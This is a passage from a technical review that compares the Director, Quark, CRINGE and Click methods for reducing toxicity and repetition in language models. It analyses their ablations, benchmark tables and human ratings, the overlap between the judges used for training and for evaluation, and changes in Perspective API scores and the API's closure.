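*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* tested PPO with and without clipping, which discourages large updates, on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result for each task, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty. Quark can omit clipping because it raises the probability of every sample, with a low reward token in front of the bad ones, and unlike PPO never directly lowers a sample's probability. Its updates are ordinary language-model training steps,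 which are far less prone to the collapse PPO showed without clipping.

Quark can also reuse old samples more easily than PPO, for the same reason. PPO's calculation compares the current model with the one that wrote the text, so PPO makes a few passes over each batch of outputs and then collects new ones from the updated model. A Quark sample remains usable however much the model has changed since, and at most it needs a new reward token.

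### Which parts do the work?

Lu and colleagues ran their ablations on the toxicity task, using a validation set of prompts. The first row below is standard Quark:

| New samples come from | Quantiles used in training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with the highest reward token | All | 0.035 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Current model with random reward tokens | All | 0.109 | 12.4 | 0.80 |
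| Original model | All | 0.183 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| Current model with the highest reward token | Best only | 0.014 | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Current model without reward tokens | Best only | 0.146 | 14.2 | 0.73 |

When all the samples come from the original model, Quark is close to a Decision Transformer for text. The model trains on a fixed source and gets no feedback on the mistakes it makes after updates. This version lowers toxicity probability on the test prompts to 0.183, from 0.52 for unmodified GPT-2 Large. Sampling from the model as it improves lowers it to 0.035. Both the labels and the repeated sampling therefore contribute substantially to the reduction.

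Repeated sampling helps because the model sometimes writes toxic text even after $r_5$, especially for prompts that rarely came with that token in training. A model that had perfectly learned what $r_5$ means would need only one round, since the top fifth of the original model's samples should contain hardly any toxic text. When new samples are generated with $r_5$, the toxic continuations go into the pool with low labels, and better continuations of the same prompts can enter the upper quantiles. With random reward tokens, only a fifth of the new samples are generated with $r_5$, the token used after training, and toxicity probability is three times as high as with the standard method.

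Training on the best quantile alone gives the lowest toxicity in the table, but Dist-2 falls from 0.79 to 0.43, meaning the outputs contain far fewer distinct word pairs, and perplexity rises from 12.7 to 21.9. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the few sequences in the top quantile. The loop would make this worse, because the model would generate a less varied next round of samples, and the best of those would form an even narrower training set. Including the lower quantiles prevents this by keeping varied text in training, while their labels keep the model from producing text like theirs when the prompt begins with $r_5$.

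Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for robots by imitating only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded data. This often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer. On one simulated walking task, imitating the best quarter scored 80.9, compared with 74.0 for the Decision Transformer and 77.3 for imitating everything. But their recordings were fixed, so repeated rounds of training could not narrow them further. Variety also matters less for a walking robot, which needs only one good gait, than for a language model, which is of little use if it always gives similar answers.

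In the last row of the table, where the model trains only on the best quantile and without the reward token, toxicity probability rises from 0.014 to 0.146 and the variety of the text largely recovers. This is puzzling because every example in the best quantile has the same reward token, so the token carries no information and removing it should make little difference. Lu and colleagues present this row as evidence that reward tokens are useful, but the gap is too large for that explanation alone, and some other difference between the two runs may have contributed.

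The KL penalty has a modest effect. With the exact penalty, perplexity was 12.7 and toxicity probability was 0.035. With no penalty, they were 13.3 and 0.031. With an approximate penalty based on a single token's log ratio, they were 13.9 and 0.038. Lu and colleagues speculate that the approximation does badly because it adds noise.

The formula suggests a simpler reason. The log ratio has two parts, $\log p_0(y)$ and $\log p_\theta(y)$. If the ratio replaces the exact divergence in Quark's objective, the first part is constant for any given sample and has no effect on training, while the second repeats the likelihood term with a weight of 0.05. The approximate penalty would then strengthen ordinary training by 5% and would not keep the model close to the original. In PPO the same ratio does have an effect, because it changes the reward that determines how strongly each output is reinforced.

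On this reading, the run with the approximate penalty nearly repeats the run without one, and the difference of about 0.6 in their perplexities is mostly chance. The exact penalty's advantage over no penalty is also about 0.6. Lu and colleagues did not train enough repeat runs to estimate this variation, so this comparison alone cannot establish that the penalty helps. Their test of several values of $\beta$ is better evidence, because perplexity fell and toxicity rose slightly as $\beta$ increased, as one would expect from a penalty that holds the model near the original.

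Developers can also adjust this balance by changing the number of quantiles. With two quantiles, the top label covers the better half of the pool, and with ten it covers only the best tenth. Lu and colleagues found that more quantiles lowered toxicity but moved the model further from the original and made its text slightly less fluent. They tried values from two to ten and chose five.

More frequent sampling also reduced toxicity and made the text more varied for the same number of training steps. Perplexity first improved, which Lu and colleagues attribute to less overfitting on a larger pool, then worsened as toxicity fell further. They tried between one and 16 rounds of sampling and chose 16, so more rounds might have lowered toxicity further.

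## What did the original experiments find?

Both papers report large drops in toxicity, but they used very different tests. Arora and colleagues sent abusive messages to a chatbot and measured how often it gave a safe reply. Lu and colleagues had GPT-2 finish ordinary sentences, 25 times each, and measured how often at least one of the 25 endings was toxic.

### Director and the abusive user

The chatbot was the 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Meta had trained on Reddit conversations. Arora and colleagues gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as if a user had typed them. The unmodified chatbot tended to give toxic replies of its own, often repeating the same insults. A separately trained classifier then labeled each reply as safe or unsafe.

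The contradiction test used a version of BlenderBot further trained on dialogue. The prompts came from DECODE, a dataset in which people had marked contradictory replies, and a second classifier checked for contradictions. Both tests measured quality by F1 on ConvAI2, a set of friendly conversations, because a guardrail should not make ordinary small talk worse.

| Method | Safe replies | F1 (safety model) | Replies without contradictions | F1 (contradiction model) |
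|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 77.0% | 0.171 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.153 | 87.0% | 0.171 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 88.0% | 0.163 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 | 91.5% | 0.177 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.156 | 92.1% | 0.171 |

The chatbot drafts several complete replies, and the reranker picks the one that a classifier scores highest. PACER is a faster variant of FUDGE that also ranks complete replies.

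On toxic messages, Director cut unsafe replies from 39.3% to 9.7%, while F1 fell by only 0.003. No other method reduced them nearly as much. The reranker still gave an unsafe reply a quarter of the time, even though, according to the paper's appendix, it chose replies with the same classifier that later graded them. Presumably, all of its drafts were unsafe in those cases. Director intervenes at each word, so it can produce replies that the unmodified chatbot would never have drafted.

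The pattern was similar for a BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. The larger model started out less safe, at 56.1%. Director raised this to 86.2%, while F1 went from 0.156 to 0.155. Arora and colleagues reused the settings from the smaller model, so separate tuning might have improved the result.

Human raters judged the replies more harshly than the classifier did. In a sample of 150, they rated 107 (71%) of Director's replies safe, compared with 54 (36%) of the unmodified chatbot's. The classifier's figures on the full test set were 90% and 61%. With 150 samples, chance could shift Director's figure by about 7 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the 19-point gap. The raters confirmed the improvement, but they also found nearly three in ten of Director's replies unsafe. When asked which reply was better, they chose Director's 67 times and the unmodified chatbot's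 17 times, and called the other 66 pairs ties.

Director often stayed safe by apologising. When a user swore at it and accused it of harassment, it replied, "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues concede that such replies can be generic or drift off topic, but add that "this might be a good strategy", which is probably true for plain abuse. Other replies missed the point. When a user said that they would stop editing Wikipedia and that the recipient did not deserve to be an administrator, Director thanked them for the offer and said it had no time.

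F1 can't show how common such replies are, because it was measured on the friendly ConvAI2 conversations, not on the answers to toxic messages. The raters' overall preference is the only published measure that could reflect both the safety and the relevance of those answers. When raters had a preference, they favoured Director by about four to one.

Arora and colleagues attribute the slight rise in the language-model head's perplexity to the shared core having to serve two tasks, and think that larger models might not have this problem. They publish no figures for the rise.

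Director's lead is much smaller on contradictions. PACER came within 0.6 percentage points of it and had a higher F1, so Director's main advantage there is speed. Label normalisation widened the lead to 2.7 points. On the validation data, used to choose each method's settings, Director had reached about 97% and PACER about 90%. Director dropped about five points on the test data, while PACER stayed about the same. Some of Director's validation lead probably came from picking the best of many configurations.

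The published examples suggest that Director avoids contradicting itself partly by asking questions. In three of four conversations, its reply includes a question to the other speaker, such as whether they have any hobbies besides Instagram, while none of the unmodified chatbot's replies include one. Four hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but a chatbot that keeps changing the subject would do well on this test.

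### Quark and the ordinary sentence

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the same ones Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts. They ran Quark and PPO themselves and took the toxicity figures for the other methods from the DExperts paper. They also tried all the methods on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts not used to train Quark.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Toxicity probability on story prompts |
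|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.85 | 0.610 |
| DAPT (further training on clean web text) | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.363 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.050 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

About half the prompts led unmodified GPT-2 to produce at least one toxic continuation, compared with about one prompt in 29 after Quark's training. If the risk per continuation were the same for every prompt, about one continuation in 35 would have been toxic before the training and one in 700 after it.

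Quality fell slightly. Perplexity rose by about 10%, and Dist-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80, which means the continuations shared more word pairs. Dist-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.84. PPO lost the same amount of variety, while the decoding methods lost almost none.

Quark was less toxic on the story prompts than on the kind of prompt used in its training, whereas unmodified GPT-2 was more toxic on the story prompts. The training had evidently reduced toxicity on more than one type of prompt. On the story prompts, Quark's perplexity was 14.5, compared with 13.0 for GPT-2, and its Dist-2 stayed at 0.82.

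Much of Quark's large lead over DExperts in perplexity is probably an artefact, because Quark's table seems to mix two scales. It lists unmodified GPT-2 at 11.31, while Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for the same model, yet the figures for DExperts, GeDi and DAPT are identical in both papers. If the older scale runs 2.25 times higher throughout, as it does for GPT-2, Quark would have a perplexity of about 28, and PPO would be level with DExperts at about 32. Quark would still be the most fluent method, by a modest margin. The sentiment results also seem to contain a typing error, listing DExperts at 25.83 where the original paper has 45.83.

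### Mostly ties

Quark's reward came from the Perspective classifier, which also produced the toxicity scores, so the human ratings are an important check. Raters compared pairs of continuations, one from Quark and one from another method, and three people judged each pair. The figures below are for the familiar type of prompt, and the last column is what remains after the other two:

| Quark compared with | Quark less toxic | Other less toxic | No difference |
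|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 79% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 76% |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 76% |

In Lu and colleagues' table of human ratings, Quark led in 32 of the 36 comparisons with other methods and tied in the other four. On the familiar prompts, it tied with DAPT and PPO on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On the story prompts, it tied with unmodified GPT-2 on topicality. These ties contradict the paper's claim that raters found Quark's text less toxic, more topical and more fluent than that of all the other methods on both types of prompt.

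The human evaluation was too small to show whether Quark is less toxic than DAPT, so their draw is compatible with DAPT's toxicity probability being ten times as high. There were at most 200 comparisons for each pair of methods on each type of prompt. By the same rough calculation as above, fewer than 2% of DAPT's continuations were toxic, so raters would have seen three or four of them at most.

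Some of the narrower leads could also be due to chance. If 14% and 10% are shares of 200 comparisons, Quark beat DExperts by 28 to 20, and 48 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. On the same assumption, Quark beat unmodified GPT-2 by 42 to 14, which is much too large a lead to attribute to chance. Raters also judged Quark's text more fluent than GPT-2's slightly more often than they judged it less fluent (26% to 19%), so the rise in perplexity does not seem to reflect a loss of fluency that readers notice.

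Lu and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, they lacked the computing resources to repeat the training often enough. This matters most for the comparison with PPO. Across 10,000 prompts, the difference between 0.035 and 0.044 is about 90 prompts, more than the choice of prompts would normally produce by chance. But a second training run of either method might have given a different score. They also implemented the PPO baseline themselves, so its score depends on how well they tuned it. The much larger drop from 0.520 does not depend on these details.

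### Changing the tone

The sentiment test measured how well each method steered GPT-2 toward a positive or negative tone, including when the prompt had the opposite tone. Liu and colleagues had selected 2,500 negative prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued negatively, so its score of 0% positive continuations results from that selection. Quark raised the share to 46.6%, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 36.4% for DExperts. When steering toward a negative tone on 2,500 positive prompts, Quark cut the share of positive continuations from 99.1% to 27.5%. On neutral prompts, it produced the requested tone at least 95% of the time, whether positive or negative.

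Steering sentiment changed the model's writing more than removing toxicity did. Perplexity rose nearly 30%, from 11.4 to between 14.5 and 14.7, and Dist-2 again fell to 0.80. More than half the continuations of negative prompts remained negative, which may be acceptable because some openings have no natural positive ending.

Raters noticed the change in tone far more often than the change in toxicity. On negative prompts, they found Quark's text more positive than unmodified GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. Compared with PPO's text, they found Quark's more positive in 16% and less positive in 6%. The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward was trained on film reviews, and in two of the three published examples the PPO model's text turns to films or acting. Quark's text doesn't, though three examples are too few to show that it generally avoids this.

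### Repetition in both papers

Besides toxicity, both groups tried to reduce repetition. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium write the next sentence of documents such as news stories, always taking the most likely token. They scored the output with a measure of their own, the Repeat Score:

$$\text{score} = n_1 \log_2 \left( \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} 2^i n_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_i} \right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of $i$-token sequences that repeat a sequence from earlier in the output or the prompt. If only single tokens recur, the logarithm is 1 and the score is the number of repeated tokens. Longer repeated phrases raise the score. Arora and colleagues describe a score of 21 as equivalent to 21 repeated tokens, but the score can't be a literal count, because unmodified GPT-2 scored 74.8 with outputs that averaged 51 tokens.

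Director lowered the score to between 20.5 and 25.3, depending on how the program labelled repeated phrases. F1 was between 0.112 and 0.117, compared with 0.117 for GPT-2. In the best version, the raw count of repeated single tokens fell from 25.8 to 12.0 per output, and that of repeated three-token sequences fell from 15.0 to 1.5.

Part of the gain came from shorter outputs, since Director's averaged about 30 tokens. When the researchers fixed the length at 52 tokens, the score was 36.0, so shorter text accounts for roughly a quarter of the improvement. When they had both versions of GPT-2 Large write exactly 60 tokens, repeated three-token sequences fell from 12.1 to 1.4 and F1 was the same.

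Simpler methods did about as well. Unlikelihood training on the model's own generated sequences scored 16.3 with a slightly higher F1 of 0.119, though it requires generating text during training. A rule that stops the model from writing the same three-token sequence twice scored 21.0 without any training. In the published examples, however, the rule still let the model repeat a statement in slightly different words, such as where a Star Wars panel would take place.

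Lu and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, continue Wikipedia articles. It too always chose the most likely token. Diversity is Quark's repetition reward, described earlier, which reaches 1 when nothing repeats. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. Perplexity is the model's own, measured on human text. Raters scored overall quality out of 5.

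| Training | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text | Raters' overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 0.04 | 0.03 | 24.2 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 0.74 | 26.2 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.69 | 28.6 | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 0.67 | 0.82 | 28.0 | 3.87 |

Quark greatly reduced repetition, but 40% of the two-token sequences in its text were still repeats, down from 69%. Unlikelihood training removed more repetition but damaged the text more. In a published example about a military officer's career, the model trained with unlikelihood produces a few sentences and then a string of stray symbols, while the Quark model keeps describing one promotion after another in similar phrases.

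The two methods worked best together. Raters gave the combination 3.87, close to the 4.07 they gave the real Wikipedia text. The combination's version of the officer's biography is fluent and varied, but it says he died in 1953 and married in 1963. Reducing repetition did not make the text consistent, and the diversity score would not detect the error.

These results do not show whether Director or Quark is better at removing repetition. The models differ in size, the documents differ in kind, and Quark's outputs were up to 128 tokens long, which gives loops much more room to develop. The two scores can't be converted exactly, but a rough estimate from the average counts in Director's experiment gives unmodified GPT-2 Medium a diversity of about 0.32 and the best Director about 0.80. By this estimate, the task in Quark's experiment was clearly harder, because Quark's final diversity of 0.35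 was only slightly above where GPT-2 Medium started in Director's test.

### Is likelihood training to blame?

In the Director paper, Arora and colleagues call Quark's success at reducing repetition moderate, "perhaps because it still uses the standard likelihood training", which makes it hard to penalise particular sequences. Quark also trains on repetitive samples, marking them with a low-reward token at the start, whereas unlikelihood training and Director's classifier penalise unwanted tokens directly.

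The gain from adding unlikelihood to Quark supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues similarly attribute unlikelihood's lead to its differentiable loss, which captures repetition directly. But unlikelihood also identifies the individual tokens that repeat, while Quark's reward is a single number for a whole continuation. Quark's weaker result could come from this lack of detail rather than from its likelihood loss.

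A later method helps to separate the two possibilities. In *CLICK*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) ran the same Wikipedia test, labelling each whole continuation as repetitive or not. Their method pairs a repetitive continuation with a better one for the same prompt and trains the model to make the repetitive one less probable than the better one by a set margin. Diversity reached 0.72, about twice Quark's score, without any token-level labels. Perplexity on human text rose to 31.8, so ordinary language modelling also suffered more.

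However, a direct penalty alone was not enough, and much of the advantage over Quark came from choosing the right samples to compare. When Zheng and colleagues paired samples at random, diversity was only 0.43. Their best version paired each repetitive sample with the most probable good sample among those to which the model still assigned a lower probability than the repetitive one.

The explanation fits toxicity poorly, because Quark used the same likelihood loss there and removed most of the toxic output. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) also used ordinary likelihood loss. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, with a control token before each sentence marking it as good or bad. The average toxicity score of the models' unprompted text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. This approach also balanced low toxicity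 and general ability better than unlikelihood training did.

Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked substantially better before each sentence than before a whole document. Quark puts one reward token before the prompt, and that token has to influence up to 20 further tokens in the toxicity test and up to 128 in the repetition test. Its effect may fade over the longer distance, which would help explain why the same loss worked so much better on toxicity. Neither original paper tested this.

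*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) offers another possible explanation, tracing the problem to repetition in the training data. Its experiments reduced repetition by making the model ignore some of the repeated words in its training text. The paper argues that earlier remedies, including those designed to fix the likelihood objective, worked mainly because they penalised repetition in the data. If so, Quark has a particular disadvantage, because it deliberately generates repetitive samples and trains on them. Although Quark marks these samples with low-reward tokens, what the model learns from them may still affect its output when it is given a high-reward token.

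Quark still learned to repeat less under likelihood training with labels. Its reward rose steadily over the 60,000 training steps, and adding the unlikelihood loss made it rise faster.

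## Do the results hold up when others test them?

Other researchers have mostly used Director and Quark as baselines for newer methods. Director reduced toxic replies in two such tests, one at Meta and one at Tsinghua University in Beijing. There is less later evidence on Quark, because some papers copy its published scores instead of running it. The results of all these comparisons depend heavily on the classifier that grades the replies.

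### Meta's second test of Director

Adolphs and colleagues repeated Director's safety and contradiction tests in their November 2022 paper on the CRINGE loss. Three of Director's four authors also worked on that paper, so the same laboratory reran the tests and this is not an outside check.

CRINGE changes only the training. Suppose a reply labelled as bad continues "You are" with "stupid". Training picks one of the model's five likeliest alternatives at that position, say "right", and adds the penalty

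$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

where $s^-$ is the logit of "stupid" and $s^+$ that of "right". If the two logits are equal, the penalty is 0.69. Once "stupid" is 3 lower, the penalty is only 0.05. In the full method, the trained model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and a second round of training uses the old and new examples together.

| Method | Safe replies | F1 (safety model) | Replies without contradictions | Safe replies according to Perspective |
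|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 59.4% | 0.159 | 79.3% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 0.165 | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Director | 95.2% | 0.164 | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 0.165 | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, full method | 99.9% | 0.166 | 96.5% | 99.9% |

Director did better here than in its own paper, where it gave safe replies 90.3% of the time. CRINGE's lead on safety is less convincing because it appeared only in the second round, when the same classifier labelled the new replies and graded the final test. After the first round, which used only the original labels, CRINGE was slightly behind Director.

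Perspective, which was not used to train either method, gives Director and CRINGE the same score on the test prompts. On the validation prompts, CRINGE scores higher, at 99.6% to Director's 97.7%. Director's perfect test score is a little odd, since no other method's score differed by more than 1.5 points between the two sets of prompts.

A reply can also count as safe without being good. When a user sent an obscene phrase, the CRINGE model generated a reply saying it was sorry the user felt that way, asking whether they had any pets and mentioning its cat.

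Adolphs and colleagues also tested both methods on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad for any reason. Director raised F1, the word overlap with a good human reply, from 0.149 to 0.168, but unlikelihood training reached 0.175 and CRINGE 0.178. Director therefore works for more than toxicity, though simpler changes to the training loss worked better on this task.

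### Dialogues in which people provoke the chatbot

The Tsinghua test is harder and more independent. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the training method Click, used the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which people tried to get a chatbot to write something unsafe. The messages can look harmless. In one conversation, the user asks what the chatbot thinks of the Black Lives Matter movement and then whether it likes people of all races.

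Every method started from a small BlenderBot. Each model wrote 25 replies per conversation, and toxicity probability is again the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean replies | 0.450 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 6.3 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 9.1 | 0.42 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.9 | 0.40 |
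| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.9 | 0.26 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.5 | 0.49 |

Click did best and Director came second. All three methods that steer decoding did much better than further training on clean replies, while CRINGE did barely better and unlikelihood did very slightly worse. The decoding methods' advantage over CRINGE and unlikelihood does not extend to training methods in general, because Click changes only the training.

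Director made replies safer but less varied. Its Dist-2 was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for further training on clean replies. The original Director paper measured quality by F1, which could easily have failed to show this loss. A stock phrase may partly explain it. In several published examples, the chatbots avoid a difficult message by asking whether the user wants to talk about something else. When a user described people getting hurt while surfing, Director suggested talking about Mountain Dew. If such deflections are labelled as safe in the data, a strong classifier will keep steering replies towards them.

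Zheng and colleagues gave the classifier a strong influence on decoding. They tried gammas of 10, 15 and 20 and chose 10, whereas Arora and colleagues chose 5 for their safety test. A gamma of 5 might have preserved more variety but let more toxic replies through.

Human raters noticed little difference in quality. Across 100 conversations, they found Click's reply more fluent than Director's 19% of the time and less fluent 17% of the time, and they rated the two equally relevant. But the raters saw only one reply from each method, whereas Dist-2 compares 25 replies to the same conversation. Someone who provokes the chatbot repeatedly would be more likely to notice the repetition.

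### Why Director and CRINGE change places

CRINGE beat Director at Meta and lost badly to it at Tsinghua. Several things changed between the two tests, and no experiment separates them.

One is the number of training rounds. Zheng and colleagues describe CRINGE only as a token-level loss and do not mention a second round, so they probably trained it for just one. In Meta's experiments, CRINGE was also slightly behind Director after one round.

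The settings also favoured Director. Zheng and colleagues gave the CRINGE penalty a weight of 0.2 and tried nothing above 0.3, while Adolphs and colleagues used weights of at least 0.5 in their safety test. Director's decoding gamma was twice the original value.

The most interesting difference is how the chatbots chose their replies. Meta's test used beam search, which keeps track of several partial replies and returns one of the most probable. The Tsinghua test drew 25 random samples and counted the conversation as toxic if any one of them was. Suppose CRINGE has pushed the logit of "stupid" to 3 below that of "right". If "right" has a probability of 0.6, "stupid" still has about 0.03. Beam search will rarely choose "stupid", and the penalty is already so small that it does little to lower the logit further. In 25 random draws, however, "stupid" would come up at least once about 53% of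 the time, unless nucleus sampling excluded it.

Director's classifier also acts on less likely tokens. With a gamma of 10, it lowers the probability of a token that scores 0.5 by a factor of about 360 relative to one that scores 0.9. This protects well against repeated sampling, but it also explains why the replies become so alike.

The two papers' numbers are easier to reconcile than their rankings suggest, because a method that rarely gives a toxic reply can still fail in almost half of conversations when a user can ask 25 times. A 0.437 probability of at least one toxic reply in 25 requires an average of only 2.3% toxic replies if every conversation carries the same risk, and more if the risk is concentrated in some of them. In Meta's tests, 5.5% of CRINGE's replies were unsafe after one round.

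The Tsinghua test is the more informative of the two for a product that people will provoke. It supports Director's main claim and shows a drawback that the first tests did not.

### Quark's copied scores

Zheng and colleagues also included Quark, but only in their repetition test, where they copied its scores from the original paper. They could not ask people to compare Quark's text with Click's because Lu and colleagues had not released it. Zheng and colleagues tested Director only on toxicity, so their paper does not compare the two methods either. No published study seems to run Director and Quark on the same task.

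Click's sentiment test allows a rough comparison with Quark. Zheng and colleagues did not test Quark, but they used the same prompts and sentiment classifier as Lu and colleagues. Given negative prompts, Click produced positive continuations 85.8% of the time, compared with the 46.6% that Lu and colleagues reported for Quark. When the goal was to continue positive prompts negatively, Click succeeded 90.6% of the time and Quark 72.5%.

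The stronger steering made the text less predictable. When steered toward positive text, Click had a perplexity of 57.4, compared with 45.8 for DExperts. Quark's was probably well below that of DExperts, even after allowing for the different scales in the original table. Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse writing, because a continuation that turns cheerful after a gloomy opening should be hard to predict. Still, Click and Quark strike different balances between strong steering and predictable text.

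*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which presents another method for steering decoding, takes its Quark and PPO scores from the 2022 Quark paper. It lists them beside DExperts's scores from 2021 and newly computed scores. The table allows a comparison with the published numbers but provides no new evidence about Quark.

The decoding approach in general has at least one recent replication. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DExperts on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and found that none of its outputs reached a toxicity score of 0.5. The original 2021 toxicity probability of 0.128 is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, so it could correspond to as few as one toxic continuation in 180. Finding none in a modest sample would therefore be compatible with the 2021 result, but it would not establish the "perfect safety" that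 the replication reports.

### When the judge also helps to train the model

CRINGE is not the only method whose training and grading overlap. Some overlap exists in each of the main toxicity tests:

| Paper | Automatic judge | Overlap with training |
|---|---|---|
| Director | A separately trained classifier | It learned from the same labelled datasets as Director's classifier head |
| Quark | Perspective | It supplied the reward for Quark and PPO |
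| CRINGE | The judge from the Director paper | It labelled the replies for CRINGE's second round |
| Click | A classifier trained on the provoked dialogues | It labelled Click's training samples |

In each of the last three papers, a method trained on the judge's own output got the best automatic score. In Quark's main test, the two methods trained this way, Quark and PPO, did better than all the others. Their gains can still be real, since a method can learn real improvements from a reasonably accurate judge. But part of each lead may come from learning the judge's mistakes.

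In Click's test, a small rate of false alarms by the judge could explain much of Click's lead over Director. The judge agreed with human labels 82.1% of the time on the test set. Each conversation had 25 replies, so if the judge wrongly flagged three safe replies in every thousand, those errors alone would produce a toxicity probability of about 0.07. The gap between Director and Click is 0.08. Click trained on this judge's labels, so it could learn to avoid the judge's false alarms, while Director had no such opportunity. Human raters did find Click less toxic than its competitors, which suggests that at least some of the lead is real.

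Director's overlap in training data is weaker but still matters. Its classifier head and its judge are separate, and Arora and colleagues call the judge independent, but the two share datasets. If the people who labelled those datasets overlooked some kind of insult, both classifiers would learn to let it through. Outside groups have relied on the same material. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) uses a main judge trained on the Wikipedia comments and the same two families of safety dialogues.

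The human ratings in the Director paper fit this concern, since people rated 71% of Director's replies safe, while the judge rated about 90% safe. The judge's figures imply that Director removed three quarters of the unsafe replies, but the raters' figures imply a little over half.

Quark has the most direct overlap between training and evaluation, since Perspective scores its text in both. A model trained this way could replace open insults with veiled ones that Perspective misses. In the human comparison, raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's three times as often as they found it more toxic, so veiled insults can't account for the whole improvement. The sample was too small to rule out such insults in a few percent of the text.

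### Perspective's changing scores

Another problem with using Perspective to judge toxicity is that its scores have changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Perspective had scored before September 2020, in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a drop of 49%, but their counts give 46%.

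Many of the changes were corrections. The toxicity score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Conversely, 232 prompts were reclassified as toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained obscenities that the earlier version had missed. The new scores were probably better, but they weren't comparable with the old ones.

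The change also affected rankings. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models that was then about six months old. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

Most of the older baselines for reducing toxicity kept their relative positions after rescoring. DAPT, which trains a model further on clean web text, looked better. UDDIA, a decoding method from late 2022, looked worse relative to the others, although its average score for the most toxic of 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had compared new scores with baseline scores taken from the DExperts paper.

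Quark's main table also compares scores from different dates. Lu and colleagues scored their own text between January and May 2022 and reused most of the other figures from 2021. If Perspective had become more lenient in between, that would account for some of Quark's apparent improvement. Pozzobon and colleagues did not rescore Quark's text, so their results don't show how much.

This problem probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. The DExperts paper had no test on story prompts, so Lu and colleagues presumably generated and scored all the story continuations themselves in 2022. Quark reduced toxicity probability even more on those prompts than in the main test. The comparison with PPO also avoids the problem, because Lu and colleagues ran both methods. However, the exact size of Quark's advantage over DExperts on the main test is unreliable.

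Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text along with the date of scoring, so that later researchers can score every method with the same version of the scoring tool. Where the text is unavailable, they advise treating the old scores as outdated.

### After Perspective closes

Even that remedy will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will keep the tool in service only until 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another one, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted requests for access and higher usage limits only until February.

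*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It concludes that Perspective's closure makes benchmarks based on it irreproducible, because researchers can no longer recover or verify the scores. Unannounced retraining had already made results from different years hard to compare.

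To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They recommend this archive only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they advise human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them.

The archive isn't enough to repeat Quark's toxicity experiment, because Quark needs a score for every new sample the model writes during training. Developers can run Quark with another reward function, but that would be a new experiment with a different definition of toxicity. Lu and colleagues also needed the Perspective team to raise their usage limits, so an exact repeat became impractical for newcomers before the closure date.

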